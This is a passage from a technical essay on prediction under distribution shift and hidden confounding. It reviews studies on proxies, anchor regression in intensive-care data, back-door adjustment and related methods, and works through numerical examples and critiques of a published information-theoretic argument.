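Average accuracy could also conceal them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for groups of similar target examples in which accuracy on the line breaks down, and found them. To see how this can happen, suppose that a misleading correlation holds for 80% of target cases and reverses for the rest. One model has an accuracy of 80% on the first group and 60% on the second, and a model that relies more on the correlation has accuracies of 90% and 40%. The second model has the higher overall accuracy, at 80% against 76%, but is much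 worse for the smaller group. (These numbers are invented.)

The method searches for groups where the pattern fails, so it could find some by chance, and any group it finds needs checking on fresh data. If the groups are real, a developer who looked only at the overall figure would give a poor model to a hospital that mainly treats such patients.

### Tests with a deliberate reversal

When researchers build the reversal into the data, ordinary training can fail badly. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested a method that uses labelled data from several sources and a very small amount of unlabelled target data. Compared with ordinary training, the method raised target accuracy by 38.9% on Waterbirds, 49.5% on CelebA and 6.6% on coloured digits. In these datasets, the class is misleadingly associated with the background, the person's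 gender and the colour, respectively.

Most of the other methods in that comparison generalised poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training. Matching the covariate distributions can again make things worse by aligning the background or colour instead of the features that matter. Large gains are possible when a strong correlation breaks, but a developer has to pick the right method without the target labels that would identify it.

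The evidence from clinical data is less encouraging. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial misleading correlations to clinical data and reversed them in the target data. Methods for generalising to new environments improved significantly on ordinary training only when the correlation was extreme and the ordinary model did worse than chance. Even then, they did much worse than an ordinary model trained on the data without the artificial correlation. A developer who knew which feature was misleading would have done better to remove it than to rely on these methods.

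### Which kind of shift is more common?

How much stable predictors could help depends partly on how often P(Y | X) changes in practice. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular data sets with 86,000 combinations of models and settings, and found that changes in P(Y | X) were the most common kind. They also argued that existing benchmarks had implicitly focused on covariate shift, so conclusions from them might not hold when P(Y | X) changes.

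This makes it harder to attribute the success of ordinary training to covariate shift alone, though Liu and colleagues studied different data from Nastl and Hardt. Concept shift is also broader than confounding, and Liu and colleagues did not trace the changes they measured to hidden common causes. Reddy and colleagues argue that hidden confounding explains much of the shift.

A large concept shift also doesn't mean that a stable predictor would help. One can divide up a rise in risk by reweighting the source to match the target's covariates, then attributing any change in risk from the reweighting to covariate shift and the rest to the change in P(Y | X). In the running example with normal variables, this method attributes the whole rise in the source-best predictor's risk to concept shift. But when b is zero, the invariant-subspace predictor would still do far worse than the source-best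 predictor.

A later version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, reports that robust methods performed no better than ordinary ones and that their performance varied considerably with the type of shift. Many robust methods minimise the worst risk over a chosen set of possible target distributions. The choice of model, such as a particular kind of tree ensemble, and the tuning of its settings affected performance more than the size or shape of that set. Comparing a carefully tuned robust method with a carelessly tuned ordinary one could therefore make a gain from tuning look like a gain from robustness.

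Liu and colleagues also identify the kinds of cases for which P(Y | X) changes most, which can suggest what information is missing. In the earlier example of treatment and recovery, where fewer patients in the target were severely ill, the recovery rate rose by 12 percentage points among treated patients and by about 6 among the untreated. A developer who noticed this difference might ask why treated patients vary so much between hospitals and start to record severity. A model that included severity would be right in both environments.

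### Intensive care in nine databases

Intensive care has the same problem on a large scale. Doctors give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to severely ill patients, so the drugs are associated with a higher risk of death. That association can change between hospitals because their treatment policies differ. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) give this example as a reason to try anchor regression on intensive-care data.

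The dataset combined nine databases from the United States, Europe and China, with about 400,000 patients and 10 million observations. The tasks were to predict two blood measurements (creatinine and lactate) and two emergencies (acute kidney injury and circulatory failure). Each model used 100 to 200 covariates that summarised a patient's recent history.

The anchor was the name of the database, so the method penalizes average prediction errors that differ from zero within a database. A weight of k = 1 still means no penalty. Londschien and colleagues also developed a version for boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. The mathematical guarantee for anchor regression does not cover this version.

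To test on one of the six core databases, they trained on the other five. They trained on all six to test on the remaining three, which they expected to be the most different: a group of hospitals around Chicago with sparser records, a Chinese children's hospital, and a Chinese hospital database limited to patients with suspected infections.

A weight above 1 lowered the mean squared error of boosted trees predicting creatinine by around 1% in four databases and around 3% in the children's hospital. The linear version improved results by 1% to 3% in three databases and by less in two others. For kidney injury, the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure of how well a model picks out rare events, improved by about 4% in the children's hospital and about 1% in some other databases. In several cases there was no clear improvement.

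These percentages sound small, so Londschien and colleagues converted them into the number of patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model from its own data. In four cases, the anchor penalty roughly doubled this number. Once a model is fairly accurate, even a small further improvement takes a lot of extra data.

But the gains depend on choosing k well, and Londschien and colleagues could see which values worked because they had labels from the target. A developer without target labels would have to leave out one training database at a time and pick the k that gave the best predictions on the omitted ones. This procedure usually chose a k between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for the core databases but too low for the three unusual ones. The best k also depended on other settings. In the linear models, increasing the ordinary penalty on large coefficients tenfold reduced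 the best k by a factor of about ten.

The choice of anchor seemed to matter less. Londschien and colleagues also tried admission details, individual patient identifiers and diagnosis codes as anchors. Hospitals usually assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, so the codes may be consequences of the illness, and the theory does not allow anchors of that kind. Using the codes as anchors still improved predictions for some databases.

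It is uncertain how much of the improvement has to do with confounding, because the databases also differ in their equipment, their rules for admitting patients and how often staff take measurements. For example, the typical creatinine level was about 0.7 in the children's hospital, compared with 1.05 to 1.3 in the other databases. Children normally have lower creatinine than adults, which can explain such a difference without a hidden common cause.

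The database label also captures only differences in average errors, so the method could not have corrected for a change in the variance of a hidden common cause. The intensive-care results therefore do not test the kind of shift in the running example. They are evidence that penalising differences between hospitals can help in new hospitals, which is more than most earlier methods achieved on such data.

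Labels from the target often made a larger difference. With very few labeled local patients, it was best to use the outside model unchanged. With more, it was best to adjust that model to the local data, and with enough, the outside data added nothing. For five of the six core databases, the outside data were equivalent to between 1,500 and 15,000 local patients, and stopped being useful once there were around 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. For creatinine and lactate in the children's hospital, they were equivalent to only about 100 local patients, which the hospital could have collected within a few months at the rate it recorded patients.

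## Can unstable information be used without being misled by it?

Nastl and Hardt's models performed best when given every available feature, including those that nobody considered a cause of the outcome. Such a feature can help in a new environment if it carries information about the hidden common cause H, because the model then depends less on how H was distributed in the source environment.

### What a proxy adds

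Add a proxy to the running example,

P = H + N,

where N is independent noise with variance v. P has no effect on Y. A predictor with coefficients 1 on X1, b + c on X2 and q on P has the error

(1 − c − q)H − cW2 − qN + U,

so when H has variance λ its risk is

(1 − c − q)²λ + c² + q²v + 1.

Without the proxy, the source-best predictor leaves half of H in its error. With the proxy and v = 1, the best source weights are c = q = 1/3, which leave a third of H in the error. With v = 0.25, the best weights are c = 1/6 and q = 2/3, which leave a sixth.

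| Proxy | Source-best, source risk | Source-best, target risk | Lowest possible target risk | Constant-risk predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 3.50 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Noise variance 1 | 1.33 | 2.22 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| Noise variance 0.25 | 1.17 | 1.39 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The proxy lowers the target risk by 1.28 at the higher noise level and by 2.11 at the lower one. The best coefficients also change less between the source and the target. Without a proxy, the best coefficient on X2 rises by 0.4. With the lower-noise proxy, it rises by only 0.03, and the coefficient on P rises by 0.12. H shifts by the same amount in both cases, but the distribution of Y given all the covariates shifts much less with the proxy.

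A proxy also reduces the accuracy lost in the source by requiring stability. Without a proxy, the constant-risk predictor's risk in the source is 0.5 higher than that of the source-best predictor. With the accurate proxy, it is only about 0.03 higher. Several weak proxies can replace an accurate one, since four with independent noise of variance 1 are as informative as one with noise of variance 0.25. In simulations with this kind of causal structure, Reddy and colleagues likewise found that prediction error fell as they added proxies.

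All this requires P to keep measuring H in the same way. Zuo and Wang's example showed that a proxy can do harm when its noise grows, and that a more accurate proxy becomes harmful at a lower noise level because the model relies on it more. In the target, the model with the accurate proxy does worse than the model with no proxy once the proxy's noise variance exceeds 5, compared with 12.5 for the less accurate proxy.

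### The argument from information theory

Reddy and colleagues argue that hidden confounding explains both why ordinary training competes so well with methods designed for new environments and why non-causal features help. They measure a model's success by the mutual information I(Y; Ŷ), which is how much knowing the prediction Ŷ reduces uncertainty about Y, and is zero if the two are independent. As they acknowledge, it does not measure accuracy directly, because a yes-or-no classifier that is always wrong has as much mutual information with Y as one that is always right.

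Let E be the environment and φ the representation from which the model calculates Ŷ. Their general formula is

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ) + ½[I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y)] + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ)].

The terms are:

- **Conditional informativeness**, I(φ; Y | E), is what the features reveal about the response when one knows which environment a case comes from.
- **The residual**, I(φ; Y | Ŷ), is information in the features that the prediction fails to use.
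- **Feature shift**, I(φ; E), and **variation**, I(φ; E | Y), measure how much the features differ between environments, before and after taking the response into account.
- **Label shift**, I(Y; E), and **concept shift**, I(Y; E | φ), do the same for the response, before and after taking the features into account.

Several methods try to reduce one of these terms. For example, domain-adversarial training reduces feature shift, and Reddy and colleagues connect invariant risk minimisation with reducing variation.

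They then suppose that H affects both X and Y, and that X causes Y. In the causal graph, arrows from X and H meet at Y, so taking Y into account opens an extra path between the features and the environment. They infer that variation is at least as large as feature shift. Taking the features into account partly blocks the path from the environment to Y, so they infer that label shift is at least as large as concept shift. If Y causes X, they reverse both inequalities. In either case they conclude that the four shift terms cancel, leaving

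I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ).

On this basis, they say that generalisation requires learning relationships specific to each environment, and that invariant relationships alone are not enough.

### Why the four terms do not cancel

The chain rule for mutual information says that, for any three variables,

I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y) = I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ) = I(φ; Y) − I(φ; Y | E).

The two square brackets in the general formula are therefore always equal. When X causes Y, the inequalities make the first bracket zero or negative and the second zero or positive, so both must be zero. When Y causes X, the signs are reversed, and both brackets must again be zero.

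The theorem therefore holds only when I(φ; Y) equals I(φ; Y | E), which hidden confounding does not guarantee. The mistake is to infer the sizes of dependencies from a causal graph. A graph shows which variables may depend on each other, but when other paths remain open, opening or blocking one path does not determine which of two dependencies is larger.

The earlier example of treatment and recovery, with severity as the hidden common cause, is a counterexample. With equal numbers of patients from the two environments, the four terms are:

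| Term | Size in bits |
|---|---|
| Feature shift | 0.0243 |
| Variation | 0.0215 |
| Label shift | 0.0090 |
| Concept shift | 0.0062 |

Variation is smaller than feature shift, which contradicts the first inequality. Both brackets equal 0.0028. A prediction that makes full use of treatment has 0.0130 bits of information about recovery, but the two-term formula gives 0.0102, about a fifth less.

Reddy and colleagues presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. The slides, *When Shifts Happen* by Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, keep both the paired inequalities and the two-term theorem. (Abbavaram and Reddy are the same person.)

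### The results on TableShift data

The experiments used eight of the tabular tasks from TableShift, with Nastl and Hardt's division of the features into causal, arguably causal and all. The slides give these average accuracies in new environments:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
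| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Variance risk extrapolation | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

XGBoost gained 6.8 percentage points when it moved from the causal features to the arguably causal ones, but only 0.3 more from the remaining features. Adding those remaining features made three of the other methods slightly less accurate. Many arguably causal features may be causes, so most of the gain could come from including causes that the strict definition had left out. The table supports using more than the strictly causal features, but it is weak evidence that non-causal proxies help.

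The low scores for invariant risk minimisation are also hard to interpret. Each method's score is an average over five random choices of settings. When Reddy and colleagues tuned three of the methods on five of the data sets, ordinary training of a neural network reached 80.9% in new environments, group DRO 79.6% and invariant risk minimisation 65.5%. But on the diabetes task, invariant risk minimisation averaged 42.5% in the source, with a standard deviation of 36.5 points between runs. Some of those runs had evidently failed to learn the task, so they are weak evidence of how much requiring invariance reduces performance.

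Reddy and colleagues estimated the four kinds of shift in each data set to show that hidden confounding was present. Seven of the eight estimates for concept shift lie between 1.88 and 2.13, which is impossible. The response in these tasks is yes or no, so it has at most one bit of uncertainty, and learning the environment cannot remove more than that.

The chain rule provides a second check, because concept shift must equal label shift plus variation minus feature shift. The other three estimates, which may also contain errors, imply a concept shift between about 0.02 and 0.42 in the eight data sets. Reddy and colleagues' code estimates mutual information with a general-purpose library whose standard method uses distances between neighbouring data points. That method suits continuous measurements, so the many categories and repeated values in these tables may have caused the problem. The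 estimates hardly varied between random subsets of the data, but this shows only that the error was consistent.

Even correct estimates would not have established confounding. A hidden common cause can produce all four kinds of shift, but so can a change in the mechanism behind Y combined with a change in who ends up in the data. Reddy and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-4o to list possible hidden confounders. One candidate for the food-stamp task was state economic policy, which could plausibly affect both household income and who receives food stamps, but nobody measured its effect.

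They also report a test they call sign consistency. For XGBoost, conditional informativeness moved in the beneficial direction in 89% of comparisons between a smaller and a larger set of features. They take this as evidence that conditional informativeness drives accuracy. However, the formula in their appendix counts only the direction of movement and does not include accuracy. Adding features can never reduce the information that the features together contain about Y within an environment, so one would expect a high score even if the extra features did not improve accuracy in new environments.

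### Which conclusions survive

The general decomposition is correct because it averages two valid expansions of the same quantity. The claim that a proxy raises conditional informativeness is also correct, since it follows directly from the chain rule.

The claim that a proxy reduces concept shift is true in the running example but not in general. The proof relies on the statement that taking another variable into account "usually" reduces mutual information. Suppose that

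Y = X1 + H1 + H2 + U

with normal variables, and that the variance of H1 rises from 1 to 9 while that of H2 falls from 9 to 1. The distribution of Y given X1 stays the same, because the two changes offset each other. Now add a proxy for H1 alone, with noise of variance 1. Its best coefficient moves from 0.5 to 0.9, so including it creates a concept shift where there was none. It still lowers the risk in this case, from 11 to 10.5 in the source and from 11 to 4.5 in the target with the source's coefficients.

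The main conclusion holds only in a weaker form than the claim that environment-specific relationships are required. In Dharmakeerthi and colleagues' linear model, the best predictor usually changes when H shifts, so no single predictor built from the same covariates is best everywhere. A fixed predictor can still perform acceptably, as the constant-risk predictor does. A model that learns each source environment's relationship also needs some information about a new environment, where the relationship may be different again.

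Sometimes the covariates alone provide it. In the earlier version of the example where pooling reversed the slope, b was −0.7 and the mean of H was −3 in one environment and 3 in the other. Suppose that the developer adds the average of X2 in each environment, m, as a covariate. Least squares then gives

X1 − 0.2X2 + 0.5m,

which has a risk of 1.5 in both environments. If the mean of H is 10 in a new environment, the developer can calculate m there from unlabelled cases, and the risk is still 1.5, compared with 2.66 for the pooled line. Reddy and colleagues found something similar in their simulation, where a linear regression recovered the correct relationship once it had information about the environment. The method would fail if the average of X2 moved for a reason unrelated to H, such as a recalibrated instrument.

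### Adjusting for a confounder that the source data record

A developer may have recorded H in the source even though it will be missing in the target. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust text classification under confounding shift*, use a standard correction from causal inference, the back-door adjustment. It fits a model that includes the confounder and then averages over the confounder's values:

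Σ_h P(Y | X, h) P(h).

The weights P(h) are the same for every case, whatever its covariates. The model therefore stops treating X as a clue to H.

In the treatment example, where half of the source patients are severely ill, the adjusted predictions are a 70% chance of recovery with treatment and 60% without it. The unadjusted predictions are 58% and 72%. If doctors in the target treat 20% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones, the reverse of the source pattern, the recovery rates are 82% with treatment and 48% without it. The adjusted predictions are then wrong by 12 percentage points for each group, and the unadjusted ones by 24.

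If doctors keep their habits and only the share of severe cases falls to 20%, the adjusted prediction is right for treated patients but 18 points too low for untreated ones. The unadjusted predictions are too low by 12 points for treated patients and 6 for untreated ones. The adjustment protects against a change in the link between X and H, but it also ignores that link when it persists. In the running example, it would return the causal coefficients, whose target risk of 10 is nearly three times that of the source-best predictor.

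When the confounder is available in the target too, the developer can do more. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks*, considers tasks where Y causes X, as a disease causes symptoms. With one feature and one observed confounder C, the linear model is

X = β_Y Y + β_C C + noise.

The method has three steps:

1. Regress X on Y and C in the training data to estimate β_C.
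2. Subtract β_C C from X, which leaves only the part that comes from Y and noise.
3. Train the predictor of Y on this corrected feature.

The developer has to know which variables are confounders but does not need the rest of the causal graph, and one training environment is enough.

*Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases* (Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues, 2020) shows that correcting only the training data does not make the error stable, even if the model has not learned to use the confounding. The uncorrected features in the target still contain C, so the error still depends on how C and Y are correlated there.

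To illustrate the size of the problem, suppose β_Y and β_C are both 1, and Y, C and the noise each have mean zero and variance 1. Because of how patients enter the data, C and Y have a correlation of 0.5 in the source and −0.5 in the target.

| Method | Risk in the source | Risk in the target |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| C added as an ordinary predictor | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Correct the training features only | 0.50 | 1.00 |
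| Correct the training and target features | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Correcting only the training data gives the worst result in the target, no better than predicting the average for everybody. Correcting both keeps the risk constant as long as the variance of Y, the effects of Y and C on X, and the noise do not change, but it makes the result 0.06 worse in the source.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues tested the idea on accelerometer data for detecting Parkinson's disease, with age as the confounder. They fitted a logistic regression to features that a neural network had learned. One test set had the same association between age and disease as the training data, and the other had the opposite association. Performance fell considerably less from the first test set to the second when they corrected both the training and test features than when they used methods that adjusted only the training data. Correcting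 the test features requires recording the confounder, which is easy in a clinic for age but not for many other confounders.

### Learning about H from a proxy

A proxy can be useful even when it is too noisy to be a good predictor. In *Adapting to latent subgroup shifts via concepts and proxies*, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2023) consider an unmeasured subgroup whose share of the population changes between environments. They prove that the developer can use unlabelled covariates from the target to work out the best predictor there, if the source data also include a proxy for the subgroup and a "concept", a variable that carries the influence of X on Y. The target data need not include the proxy or the concept.

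The running example shows how a source-only proxy can help, although its linear equations replace the concept variable. Suppose that the developer knows that P and X2 measure H on the same scale. In the source,

- the covariance of X2 and P is 1, which is the variance of H;
- the variance of X2 is 2, so the noise in X2 has variance 1;
- the covariance of Y with X2 is 2b + 1 and with P is b + 1, and the difference between them is b.

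The developer now knows b and can subtract it from b + 1 to find that the direct effect of H is 1. In the target, X2 has variance 10. If the noise still has variance 1, H has variance 9, and the best coefficient on X2 is b + 0.9. The developer can find this predictor without target labels, and its target risk of 1.9 is the lowest possible with X1 and X2.

But the calculation attributes the whole rise in the variance of X2 to H. If the variance of the measurement noise has instead risen to 9 and that of H is still 1, the calculation gives the same coefficient, b + 0.9. The risk is then 8.3, compared with 3.5 for the source-best predictor that the developer was trying to improve.

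*Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that does not need to recover the hidden variable. One version uses a concept variable, and another uses labelled data from several source environments with different distributions of H. To illustrate the second version with the running example, suppose that H has variance 1 in one source environment and 3 in another, and that we regress both Y and P on X2.

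| Environment | Slope of P on X2 | Slope of Y on X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 0.50 | b + 0.50 |
| Source 2 | 0.75 | b + 0.75 |
| Target | 0.90 | unknown |

Between the two sources, the slope for Y increases by the same amount as the slope for P. The developer can measure the slope for P in the target without labels, and so predict a slope of b + 0.9 for Y there. If the noise in X2 had risen to 9 instead, the slope for P would have fallen to 0.1, and the method would have correctly predicted b + 0.1.

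The noise in P averages out of these slopes, so even a poor proxy works if there are enough data. For example, with a noise variance of 4, a pooled regression on the two sources that includes P as an ordinary predictor has a target risk of 2.14, while this method has a risk of 1.90 with only X1 and X2 as predictors. The method needs the proxy for a sample of target cases, but not for each new case. It also needs source environments in which H varies noticeably, and the noise in P must be unrelated to X2 and Y. A proxy that directly affects the response, or that shares measurement errors with X2, would give the wrong slope.

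### A separate model for each hidden group

If the hidden cause H has only a few values, a developer can fit one model for each value and combine them. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that P(Y | X) is a weighted average over the values of H. According to Reddy and colleagues, it uses a mixture of experts, with one expert for each value of H.

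In the treatment example, one expert covers severe cases and the other covers mild ones. Their predictions are correct in every environment, so only the weights have to change. Doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, so if s is the share of severe cases, the share of patients who receive treatment is

0.2 + 0.6s.

The developer sees that this share is 32% in the target and infers that s is 20%. Half of the treated patients and about 6% of the untreated ones are therefore severe. The combined predictions are 70% for treated patients and 78% for untreated ones, both exactly right.

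The developer must be able to learn the experts without seeing H. To do this, Prashant and colleagues' method needs a discrete proxy for H, such as a hospital ward that mostly takes severe cases. Every value of H that occurs in the target must also occur in the source. If the target had a third group of patients, more severely ill than any in the source, no expert would cover them.

The weight calculation also assumes that doctors' habits stay the same. If the share of treated patients had fallen to 32% because doctors had become more cautious about the drug, the developer would wrongly infer that the patients were less ill.

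Reddy and colleagues say that their two-term formula justifies mixtures of experts. The formula fails, but this does not undermine the method, which depends on its own assumptions about H and the proxy.

*Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026) argues that boosted trees do something similar automatically, by finding groups of cases that act as stable environments. This could explain why XGBoost had the highest accuracy in the TableShift comparison. But XGBoost was also the most accurate method on the source data, at 85.2% with all features compared with 83.6% for the ordinary neural network, so part of its lead may come from fitting tabular data better.

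### Stable predictions as substitute labels

The remaining approach needs neither a record of H nor a proxy for it. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood and colleagues (2023) use a stable predictor's outputs in the target as rough labels, and learn from these how the unstable features relate to Y there. They prove that this works if the stable and unstable features are independent given Y.

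In an invented example, Y is yes or no with equal probability. A stable feature S agrees with Y in 75% of cases everywhere. An unstable feature A agrees with Y in 90% of source cases but only 10% of target cases. A model trained in the source follows A whenever the two features disagree, so its accuracy falls from 90% in the source to 10% in the target. A model that uses only S is 75% accurate in both environments.

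The developer cannot see Y in the target, but can see that A agrees with S in 30% of cases. If A agrees with Y with probability a, then A and S agree with probability

0.75a + 0.25(1 − a).

Setting this equal to 0.30 gives a = 0.10, so A usually points the wrong way. The developer can reverse it and get 90% accuracy. The rough labels are wrong a quarter of the time, but the developer knows this error rate from the source and can correct for it.

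The estimate of a can be badly wrong if the independence condition fails. Suppose that in the target A is a noisy copy of S, agreeing with it in 70% of cases whatever the value of Y. The same equation gives a = 0.90, although A agrees with Y in only 60% of cases. The adapted model would follow A and be 60% accurate, whereas S alone would have been 75% accurate. A hidden cause that affects both features could produce the same error.

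The method also doesn't suit the running example when b is zero. The stable prediction in that case is X1, which is unrelated to X2, so fitting X2 to the substitute labels gives it a weight of zero. The result is the invariant-subspace predictor, with a target risk of 10. X1 and H contribute separately to Y, so X1 carries no information about H. The method is better suited to features that are effects of Y, such as two symptoms of the same disease, because each then carries information about the other through Y.
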